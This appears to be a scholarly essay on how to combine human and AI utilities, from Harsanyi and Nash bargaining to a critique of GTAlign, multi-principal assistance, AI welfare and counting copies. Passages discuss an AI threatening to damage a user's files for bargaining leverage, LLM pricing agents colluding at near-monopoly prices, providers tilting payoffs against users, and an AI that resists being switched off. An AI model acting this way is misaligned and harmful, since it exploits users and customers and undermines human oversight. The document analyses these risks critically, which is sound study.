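For example, suppose the AI in the sharing game acts for a second person, and that the two people's scales are comparable. Suppose also that each person's well-being is the square of their utility, so that utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to well-being of 0, 1, 4 and 9. Both people are then so cautious that they are indifferent between well-being of 4 for certain and a gamble that averages 6. Mutual sharing still has the highest total utility, 4 against 3. But its total well-being is 8, compared with 9 when only one person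 shares. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would therefore want one person to exploit the other.

Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts his axioms will choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of these utilities. In his view, refusing to call the utilities welfare only hides that such a person is a utilitarian. Sen thought that people have a notion of welfare gaps that doesn't come from gambles, and that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these gaps match the ones measured from gambles.

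Later writers disagree about how much of Sen's objection survives. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem in which one rule must apply to every possible set of individual utilities, not just one set, and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) addressed Sen's charge that the theorems are hardly relevant to ethics, and examined rankings of riskless options that can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. John Weymark, who had formalised Sen's criticism, returned to it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not think their proposal settled the normative question.

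Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" didn't refer to any one numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't settle whether the gap between two lives was twice the gap between two others. In her view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague term precise and showed what followed, so he didn't confuse utility with a quantity that was already well defined.

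Her defence works best for people. An AI that maximises expected reward has a utility function in the gambling sense because its developers wrote one. Harsanyi's theorem would apply to that function whether or not it measures how well things go for the AI.

### Multiplying the gains

Nash avoided interpersonal comparison by asking what two people would agree to, instead of what would be best overall. He measured each player's payoff from the disagreement point and set four requirements for the solution:

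- It doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the utility functions.
- No other possible agreement is better for both players.
- If the situation is symmetric, the players gain equally.
- Removing options that the players wouldn't have agreed on changes nothing.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(*u*_H − *d*_H)(*u*_A − *d*_A),

where *d*_H and *d*_A are the disagreement payoffs. In the sharing game these are 1 and 1. Mutual sharing has a product of 1 × 1 = 1, and no joint plan, including those that use chance, does better. If someone multiplies the AI's payoffs by *k*, its disagreement payoff becomes *k* as well, so the product for every agreement is *k* times as large. The order of the agreements stays the same, and mutual sharing wins whether *k* is 1/4 or 4. Adding a constant to the AI's payoffs has no effect at all, because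 it cancels in the subtraction.

Nash's proof uses this freedom to rescale the utilities so that each player gains exactly 1 at the agreement with the largest product of gains. It then shows that no other agreement has total gains above 2. The product rule therefore also picks the highest total on a scale chosen so that both players gain equally at that agreement.

Nash illustrates the rule with two people who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4, or 56.

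Multiplying Jack's utilities by 5 does not change the exchange that solves the bargaining problem. To maximise the sum of their utilities, however, Bill would have to hand over everything he owns in return for the pen, which would leave him 2 units worse off than if he had not traded.

### Threats and caution

The product rule depends on the disagreement point, and a player may be able to change that. Suppose the AI can threaten to damage the human's files if they don't reach an agreement, so that the human would get −2 instead of 1. Carrying out the threat would also cost the AI something, and leave it with 0.5. The agreement now has to maximise

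(*u*_H + 2)(*u*_A − 0.5).

When both players share, the product is 4 × 1.5 = 6. But if the human always shares and the AI shares only three times out of four, the human gets 1.5 and the AI 2.25, so the product is 3.5 × 1.75, or about 6.1, which is the maximum. The AI gains 0.25 from a threat that it never carries out and would hurt both players. Nash later extended the model to let the players choose their threats before bargaining.

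Threats don't affect the sum, because it doesn't depend on a disagreement point. A designer who uses the product instead can protect the human from threats by fixing the disagreement point in advance, for example at what the human could achieve without the AI.

The rule also favours the player who is less averse to risk. Suppose a human and an AI have to divide 100 units of money and get nothing if they disagree. The AI's utility is the amount it receives, while the human's is the square root of the amount they receive. If the human receives *x*, the product of the two utilities is (100 − *x*)√*x*, which is highest at *x* ≈ 33.3, so the human gets a third. If both were indifferent to risk, they would get half each. Since people tend to be risk-averse and developers can easily build an AI that isn't, the rule would usually favour the AI.

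Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled, which the symmetry requirement expresses, and that they knew each other's preferences. Both assumptions may fail between a person and a capable AI, so the product is easier to defend as a rule that a designer imposes than as a prediction of what the two would agree to on their own.

### A language model trained on joint welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, apply a rule of this kind to a chatbot. They treat a conversation as a game in which the user can ask a vague or a detailed question. The model can answer directly, answer and add a question that extends the conversation, or only ask for clarification. Their example has these payoffs, with the user's first:

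| | Direct answer | Answer plus question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague question** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Detailed question** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium is for the human to ask a vague question and the AI to answer it directly, which gives each a utility of 1. Zhu and colleagues call this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has an incentive to abandon an outcome that would give both 3.

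The game between the user and the model isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because only the user has an incentive to abandon cooperation when the other cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the sharing game, defecting is best for both players whatever the other does. Here, a user who switches from a detailed question to a vague one gets 4 instead of 3 if the model's reply stays the same, but the model's best reply to a detailed question is the cooperative one, which gives it 3 instead of 1.

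This matters because users normally speak first. A self-interested model answers a vague question directly and gives a detailed one a thorough answer. A user who expects this asks a detailed question, as a Stackelberg leader would, because it gives them a payoff of 3 rather than 1. The model also gets 3, so they reach the joint optimum even though neither is maximising joint utility.

Zhu and colleagues describe a slightly different order, in which the model asks for clarification, the user adds detail, and the model then gives its full answer. The model's payoff first drops from 1 to 0, then rises to 3. But a self-interested model that planned a few steps ahead would also accept the initial loss.

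A joint objective can even make the result worse. The next table shows how different models would reply, and what happens if the user knows this and asks whichever question is better for them:

| What the model does | Reply to a vague question | Reply to a detailed question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own payoff | Direct answer | Answer plus question | 3, 3 |
| Maximises the product, given the question | Direct answer | Answer plus question | 3, 3 |
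| Maximises the sum, given the question | Answer plus question | Answer plus question | 4, 0 |
| Finds the best pair of actions and plays its part | Answer plus question | Answer plus question | 4, 0 |

If a model replies generously to everything, the user has no reason to put effort into the question. By not making the effort, the user gains 1, but the total falls from 6 to 4. The last row is closest to the procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which the model picks the pair of actions with the highest joint welfare. Real users may not exploit the model's generosity, and the model draws up a new table for each message, so this is a weakness of the example more than a prediction about chatbots.

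### The reward

The joint welfare that Zhu and colleagues use in training is

*W* = √(*UL*),

where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* is the model's. For outcomes without risk, the square root ranks replies in the same order as Nash's product with a disagreement point of zero for both sides.

They choose the square root of the product from a family of formulas that runs from the plain average to the smaller of the two values. They want *W* to treat the two sides alike, rise when either side gains, and be zero if either side gets nothing. But the harmonic mean, 2*UL*/(*U* + *L*), also meets those conditions. Unlike the harmonic mean, the square root also meets Nash's requirement that the units shouldn't matter, which they don't mention.

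Each welfare score is itself a weighted sum:

| Component | Weight in the user's welfare | Weight in the model's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Response length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning, so less waiting | 0.3 | – |
| Reasoning in the required format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

The length component favours 100 to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the user and 500 to 1,500 for the model.

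Nothing in the model's column measures a benefit to the model. The user also wants answer quality, and the format and payoff table are part of the researchers' method. The score doesn't address whether a language model has any welfare. Much of the conflict between the two "players" also comes from the method, because the model's score rewards writing out a payoff table and the user's score penalises the wait.

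During training, the model sometimes gave both sides equal payoffs in every cell of its table. Zhu and colleagues thought this made the problem trivial, so they reward the model for giving the two sides different payoffs. But a table with equal payoffs everywhere describes a common-payoff game, which is what an assistance game assumes. Their rule therefore discourages the model from treating the user's interests as its own. Their own example would also score lower under this rule, because two of its six cells have equal payoffs.

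### Training and results

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. They took 9,000 prompts from four sets, covering mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and kept a tenth for testing. They first trained the model to imitate sample responses from two larger models, then used reinforcement learning. Before each answer, the model had to reason about the situation, write a payoff table and analyse it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the quality of the answers.

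For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the user's welfare alone, on the model's welfare alone and on an equally weighted sum. These are the average scores across the four sets, calculated from the results for each one:

| Trained to maximise | User's welfare | Model's welfare | √(*UL*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's welfare | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Model's welfare | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
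| Sum of the two | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| √(*UL*) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

GTAlign's joint welfare was on average 7.2 per cent higher than that of the best alternative on each set, and its answer quality was 4.9 per cent higher. On three unfamiliar sets, joint welfare was 10.5 per cent higher and answer quality was 7.4 per cent higher.

The joint welfare result follows partly from how the measure is defined, because *L* includes the format. A perfect answer without the required reasoning could score at most √0.6, or 0.77. The copy trained on the user's welfare was not rewarded for using the format and followed it in only 8 to 20 per cent of its responses, so it was bound to score badly on joint welfare.

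That copy scored higher than GTAlign on user welfare in three of the four sets. GTAlign's answers had higher quality scores on all four, so the copy's lead must come from the components for response length and waiting time. Which model is better for users therefore depends on whether those two components should make up half of the user's welfare score.

GTAlign also scored higher than the sum-trained copy on the plain sum, 1.29 to 1.23. A model that had fully learned to maximise the sum couldn't have scored lower, so the square root seems to have been easier to learn from. That is a practical reason to use the square root, but it doesn't show that it is the right definition of joint welfare.

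The same judge scored answers in training and in testing, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers this judge scores highly. According to the paper, a model scores 1 for responding to a harmful request by suggesting something safe and 0.5 for merely refusing, but the published instructions to the judge reverse these scores.

In the one test that involved people, three raters scored answers to 20 questions from each set for satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5. GTAlign averaged 4.15, 11.3 per cent above the 3.73 for the copy trained only to imitate sample responses. The raters didn't see answers from the copies trained on the user's welfare or on the sum, so the test can't show that people prefer a model trained on joint welfare to one trained only on the user's welfare. Satisfaction rose with joint welfare (a correlation of 0.77), but answer quality is the largest component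 of both welfare scores and could explain the correlation by itself.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the weights by 0.1 in each direction and concluded that their chosen weights lie in a stable region. Some settings appear twice in their results, with scores up to 2.9 points apart. The chosen weights beat most alternatives by about that much or less, so chance could explain many of the differences.

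### When the pricing plan changes

The model's welfare can also represent the interests of the company that runs it. Under a subscription, users pay a fixed fee, so the company saves money if responses are short. If users pay by the token, they want short responses, but the company earns more from long ones.

GTAlign can adjust to this without further training. Suppose the training rewards assumed a subscription and the provider switches to charging by the token. A program pauses the model after it writes its payoff table, subtracts a token cost from the user's payoffs, and lets the model continue from the revised table. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the model then answers directly instead of asking a clarifying question. For a switch in the other direction, the program subtracts the cost from the model's payoffs.

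The adjustment counts the user's extra cost but not the provider's extra revenue. Adding the revenue would push the model back towards longer conversations, so the "mutually beneficial" reply depends on which of the provider's interests someone chooses to include in the table.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could rewrite the payoffs to serve itself at the user's expense. They see two safeguards: auditors can read the table, and joint welfare approaches zero if the user's welfare does. The second gives little protection against smaller changes. Suppose one reply gives the user 0.8 and the model 0.5, while another gives the user 0.5 and the model 0.7. The first has the higher joint welfare, 0.63 against 0.59. If the provider subtracts 0.3 from the model's welfare for every reply, the scores become 0.40 and 0.45, and the second reply wins. Subtracting the same amount for every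 reply shouldn't affect the choice, but it does here because the formula measures welfare from zero instead of from a disagreement point. A provider can therefore tilt the result towards itself by understating the model's welfare.

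## Whose utility belongs in the sum?

The joint utility in the sharing game adds the human's payoff to the AI's. Outside the game, an AI may serve a whole household, affect people who never use it, and depend on a company that pays to run it. It is also unclear whether the AI's payoff measures anything that matters. Adding or removing a party's payoff can change the joint optimum as much as changing the weights.

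### Several people with one AI

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to an AI that serves several principals. Each principal has a private reward function, and the AI tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the reward of whoever does worst. If people share an AI, there is an obvious case for counting everyone's reward, since anyone left out could lose everything for a small gain to someone else.

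When an AI maximises the total utility of several users, the game no longer has a common payoff. Each user cares about their own part of the total, so a user can gain by misstating what they want. A lone user gains nothing by misleading the AI, because it maximises that user's utility.

Suppose three flatmates tell an AI their ideal room temperatures, and each one's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal. Total discomfort is lowest at the average of the three ideals, so if these are 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the AI should choose 20. But the flatmate who likes 22 can claim to like 28, which raises the average of the reported ideals to 22. That flatmate then has no discomfort, while the total rises from 8 to 20.

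Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulated grid world, where a robot inferred a single reward function from the routes of two people. The second person did best by taking the route they really preferred when the two had overlapping tastes, but did better by taking a misleading route when the first person cared only about something that didn't matter to the second.

No way of combining the reports removes this problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people can have any preferences, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a best choice that doesn't depend on what others do. One lets a single person decide, and the other restricts the outcome to two options. Fickinger and colleagues show that this result also applies to an AI that learns from several people, provided those people care much more about what the AI does later than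 about their own demonstrations.

Restricting the preferences can help. Each flatmate has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, so if the AI set the heating to the median of the three reports instead of the average, the flatmate who likes 22 couldn't push it above 20 by exaggerating. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. With ideals of 20, 20 and 26, it gives a total discomfort of 36, compared with 24 for the average.

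Another remedy is to make lying reduce a person's own payoff. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) have people live with the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose each person makes one choice, worth a whole number from 0 to *M*, and counts its direct result *β* times as heavily as what the AI does afterwards. A misleading choice loses the person at least *β* and gains them at most *M*, so nobody lies if *β* is greater than *M*. Smaller values of *β* also help. When three people vote on three options, the share of preference profiles that give someone a reason to vote dishonestly falls from a third when *β* is 0 to a ninth when it is 1.

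This remedy is weakest where an AI is most useful. In the paperclip game, the human makes 2 items and the AI makes up to 90, so if there were several principals, one who gave a misleading demonstration would lose little compared with what they could gain.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the raters may want different things from the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of one existing method. It also proves that any method under which no rater can gain by lying can end up with only 1/*k* of the achievable welfare, where *k* is the number of raters.

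Their own method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic reading of the data. Honesty is nearly optimal for raters under this method, and total utility approaches the best possible as raters and data increase. The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which would fail if, say, longer answers were always more polite.

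Current assistants may have no deliberate rule for these conflicts. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), training with one user at a time doesn't teach them one, so a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. People would then gain by insisting as well as by lying.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

Even when principals are honest, a fixed weighted sum can leave all of them worse off by their own estimates if their beliefs differ. Critch and Russell (2017) show this in *Servant of Many Masters* with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

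With equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half, whatever its colour, and Alice and Bob each get 20. No other fixed weights make both of them better off. If either has more than two thirds of the weight, the robot gives that person the whole cake.

Suppose they instead agree to what is effectively a bet on the colour: Alice gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an equal split.

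Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-efficient policy has to settle bets of this kind. After the robot observes something, *o*, it should choose the action that maximises

*w*_A *P*_A(*o*) E_A[*u*_A] + *w*_B *P*_B(*o*) E_B[*u*_B].

Here *w*_A is Alice's starting weight, *P*_A(*o*) is the probability she gave to the observation, and E_A[*u*_A] is the utility she expects from the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for Bob. The robot therefore estimates each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever better predicted the observation.

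If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. The options score as follows:

- Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5.
- Cutting it in half scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.
- Giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

If each were only 60 per cent sure, giving Alice the whole cake would score 9, and the robot would cut it in half. With equal starting weights, the bet becomes worthwhile once both are more than two thirds sure. If they had the same beliefs, their weights would never shift, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

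Small differences in belief add up over time. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening each day, Bob thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and it then happens ten days running. Each day multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, so after ten days she has about 58 times as much weight as he does, and the AI hardly serves Bob.

One advantage of the rule is that it makes sharing an AI more attractive, because each party expects to be right and to benefit from being right. Critch and Russell hope this could persuade rival nations to share a powerful system rather than race to build their own.

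But the bet lowers the actual total, because giving one person the whole cake produces 30 and cutting it in half produces 40, whatever the colour. Both people favour the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. The same is true of the bet on the report, which counts against the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Predicting the colour well also doesn't show that someone needs more cake. And once the cake turns out to be green, Alice has good reason to back out.

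*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, lists further gaps. A policy that serves Alice alone is also Pareto efficient, so the result doesn't determine the starting weights. Such a policy may leave Bob with less than he would have had without an agreement. Principals may also misstate their beliefs, just as the flatmates misstate their tastes.

### People outside the game

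An AI and its users can also increase their joint utility at someone else's expense. Suppose that each act of sharing in the sharing game reduces a bystander's utility by 1.5, perhaps because the information is about them. Mutual sharing still gives the two players their highest total, 4, but the bystander loses 3, which leaves a total of 1 for all three. The Nash equilibrium, in which both players withhold, gives a total of 2, so it is better than the players' joint optimum when the bystander is included.

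Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, made an early attempt to study such effects across a society. They simulated 500 individuals who met in pairs and played games with random payoffs. Individuals without an AI saw the payoffs inaccurately, while an AI saw them exactly and could predict what an unaided person would do. Buying an AI cost money, and individuals tended to copy whoever was doing better.

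A selfish AI maximised its owner's payoff when it met an unaided person. A utilitarian one maximised the sum of its owner's payoff and the other player's. A "Human Conscious" AI tracked whether the unaided people it met were at least as well off as if they had met another person, and put them first whenever they weren't. Another type played a Nash equilibrium.

| Society | Average for people without an AI | Average for AI owners | Average for everyone |
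|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an AI | 149 | – | 149 |
| All types on sale, 54% own a selfish AI | −104 | 370 | 152 |
| Only Human Conscious AI on sale, 40% own one | 172 | 168 | 170 |
| Everyone has a utilitarian AI | – | 378 | 378 |

The average of 152 can be calculated from the other figures in its row. It is only 3 more than the 149 without any AI, so nearly everything the owners of selfish AIs gained came from the people who had none. When AIs were free, 89 per cent of the population ended up with a selfish one, nobody was left to exploit, and the average was about 150.

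Everyone did best if everyone had the utilitarian AI, but it never spread because each owner did better by giving it up. This is the sharing game on a larger scale. The Human Conscious AI spread when it was the only type available, but lost to the selfish AI when both were available. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that regulation would be necessary.

The simulation predates today's language models, its results depend on invented payoffs, and it gives the AI perfect knowledge of what everyone wants. But the commercial problem is plausible without the simulation. Few people would buy the household robot that Stuart Russell imagines in *Human Compatible* (2019), which tells its tired, hungry owner to make her own dinner because it is leaving to help people in South Sudan who need it more.

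Leaving some outsiders out of the sum can also be justified on principle. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses AI agents that phone companies to dispute a bill or cancel a subscription for a customer. The person on the other end may flatter or pressure the agent, so it has to stay loyal to the customer. An agent that gave the company's money equal weight would have no reason to ask for a refund, because a refund only moves money from one side to the other. A designer can leave the company's profits out of the sum and still protect the company by forbidding the agent to lie or threaten.

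Loyalty is harder to defend when the outsiders have nobody acting for them, as is often the case for customers when AIs set prices. Chen and colleagues' two copies of GPT-4o, for example, drifted up to the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied AI pricing in more detail. Two AI sellers set prices for 300 rounds and saw both prices after each round. Each was told to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The sellers couldn't exchange messages or know that the rival was an AI.

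In 42 runs with GPT-4, the sellers consistently charged more than the single-round Nash equilibrium price. One version of the instructions produced combined profits close to a monopolist's. Another version, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to prices that were lower but still above the equilibrium.

Under the demand formula, if each unit costs 1 to make, the equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The table gives the gains per round at each price, calculated from the formula and the corresponding standard measure of consumer benefit.

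| | Both sellers' profit | Buyers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium price | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Monopoly price | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At their joint optimum, the sellers gain about 23 and their customers lose about 39. Neither AI was built to maximise a joint utility, but repeated play let the sellers cooperate anyway, so giving each AI a selfish objective doesn't protect outsiders either. Fish and colleagues found that prices rose when they inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into an AI's notes, which suggests that the threat of retaliation helped to keep prices high.

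In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. They cite Adams and others (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This evidence comes from real markets, but it covers all kinds of AI pricing, and markups could also grow because better software helps firms judge demand more accurately.

Language models that set prices do not always keep them high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues had language models sell identical products. Models that chose a price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Models that only occasionally updated a set of price probabilities, based on a summary of their own results, moved towards the competitive price when they played copies of themselves. Bichler and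 colleagues conclude that regulators who audit only the model and its instructions could miss what determines the price.

### The company behind the AI

The column headed "AI" may actually record the utility of the company that runs the AI, as it can in GTAlign. There may be a good case for including the company's utility in the sum, but it should be labelled as the company's.

The interests of a company that deploys an AI can differ from those of its users. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within a day a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues point out that Tay's creators mainly wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. In that case, giving Microsoft's interests more weight would also have protected the people the remarks offended.

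The company that provides the AI also has to cover its costs. If sharing costs the company 1 in the sharing game and brings it nothing in return, it will eventually withdraw the AI, and the human will lose the benefit too. Computing time and electricity cost money, and an AI that ignored this would waste them.

Revenue is different, because what the provider receives from the user is what the user pays. In a sum measured in money, the two cancel. Suppose an AI can give a long answer or a short one:

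| | Worth to user | Price | Cost to run | User's gain | Provider's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Short answer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The short answer is better whatever the prices, because the total depends only on what an answer is worth and what it costs to run. But if the sum includes the provider's profit and leaves out the user's payment, the long answer scores 5 + 1 = 6 and the short one 4 + 1 = 5. The AI then recommends the long answer, because its joint utility rewards sales without subtracting what the user pays.

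The strongest reason for caution is that the provider writes the objective. It can add its own interests without telling anyone, whereas other people have to persuade someone to include theirs. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic draws a distinction similar to the one between costs and revenue. It wants Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour might cause the company, but not to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Outsiders can check Claude's behaviour against a published rule like this, although publishing it doesn't prove that training makes Claude follow it.

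### The AI itself

Once the provider's money has its own column, the AI's column should contain only what is good or bad for the AI, and it may be empty. Under Samuelson's definition, any AI that reliably maximises something has a utility function, but it doesn't follow that anything matters to the AI. A thermostat can miss its target temperature without being worse off, and a newborn baby can be well or badly off even if nobody has written down an objective for it.

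Even if an AI has welfare, its objective may not measure that welfare. An AI that maximises the human's utility might suffer while doing so, just as a devoted nurse might suffer while caring for patients.

Russell would leave the AI's utility out of the sum. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should place no intrinsic value on its own wellbeing or survival. One reason is safety. In the off-switch example, an AI with a private benefit from acting stopped deferring to the human once the benefit was large enough. An AI whose objective includes no interests of its own doesn't have this reason to resist, and a company can't pass off its own interests as the AI's. Russell says a machine would look after animals to the extent that people care about them, and an AI's welfare would presumably count in the same indirect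 way.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will soon have welfare that matters morally. They suggest looking for signs of consciousness and robust agency in how a system is built, and they want companies to start assessing their models and preparing policies now. Their argument rests on uncertainty, so it doesn't require the belief that current systems feel anything.

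In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would follow if some AIs had welfare. Such minds could be cheap to copy, run much faster than a brain and perhaps feel much stronger pleasures, so maximising the sum of everyone's welfare might mean giving them almost everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even a split of 99.99 per cent for digital minds and 0.01 per cent for people could suit both sides fairly well, if digital minds made the economy so large that people still became very rich. People would have to trust that they would keep their share.

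Companies have taken different positions on AI welfare. In August 2025, Anthropic allowed some Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Its 2026 constitution leaves Claude's moral status open. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that even seems conscious, because people would start campaigning for its rights.

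What an AI should maximise is a separate question from how people should treat it, so these views conflict less than they appear to. Developers could follow Russell in leaving the AI's welfare out of its objective and still refuse to build or use it in ways that might make it suffer. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't depend on the answer to either question, because they are meant to keep people safe. But there is something uncomfortable about deliberately building a being that has a welfare and gives that welfare no weight.

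### Counting copies

If the AI's welfare belongs in the sum, the designer has to decide how many AIs there are. Suppose three identical copies of the AI play the sharing game as a single player, and each receives the AI's full payoff. The human's information can benefit all three, since copying it takes no effort.

| Outcome | One AI | Three copies | One AI with payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
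| Both share | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Only the human shares | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Only the AI shares | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Both withhold | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Three copies of the AI change the total exactly as tripling the AI's payoffs does. The total is now highest when the human shares and the AIs withhold, which leaves the human with 0. With two copies, this outcome would tie with mutual sharing.

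Tripling one AI's payoffs has the same effect on the sum as counting three copies of it, but the reasons for accepting the larger total differ. Tripling the payoffs only changes the units. Three copies might be three beings that each gain 3, or they might be three runs of a program that feels nothing, in which case starting two more has created no extra welfare.

The problem remains even if the designer is unsure which it is. Suppose the designer sees a 1 per cent chance that each copy's payoff measures a real welfare, and so gives it 1 per cent of a human's weight. With more than 200 copies, the AIs' combined weight exceeds 2 and the human again gets 0. A data centre could start that many in moments, so whoever controls the computers could determine which outcome maximises the sum.

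Nash's product of gains is less sensitive. If each of *n* copies counts as a separate bargainer, the rule maximises

(*u*_H − 1)(*u*_A − 1)^*n*.

With two or more copies, the best joint plan has the human always share and the AIs share with probability (*n* + 4)/(2*n* + 2). The human's payoff is then (*n* + 4)/(*n* + 1), which is 1.75 with three copies and 1.27 with ten. The payoff falls towards 1 as the number of copies grows, but never below 1, because the human gets 1 without an agreement.

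A designer could also give all copies of an AI a fixed total weight, however many there are. Nobody could then gain influence by running more copies. But if each copy has its own welfare, every new copy would reduce the weight given to the others.
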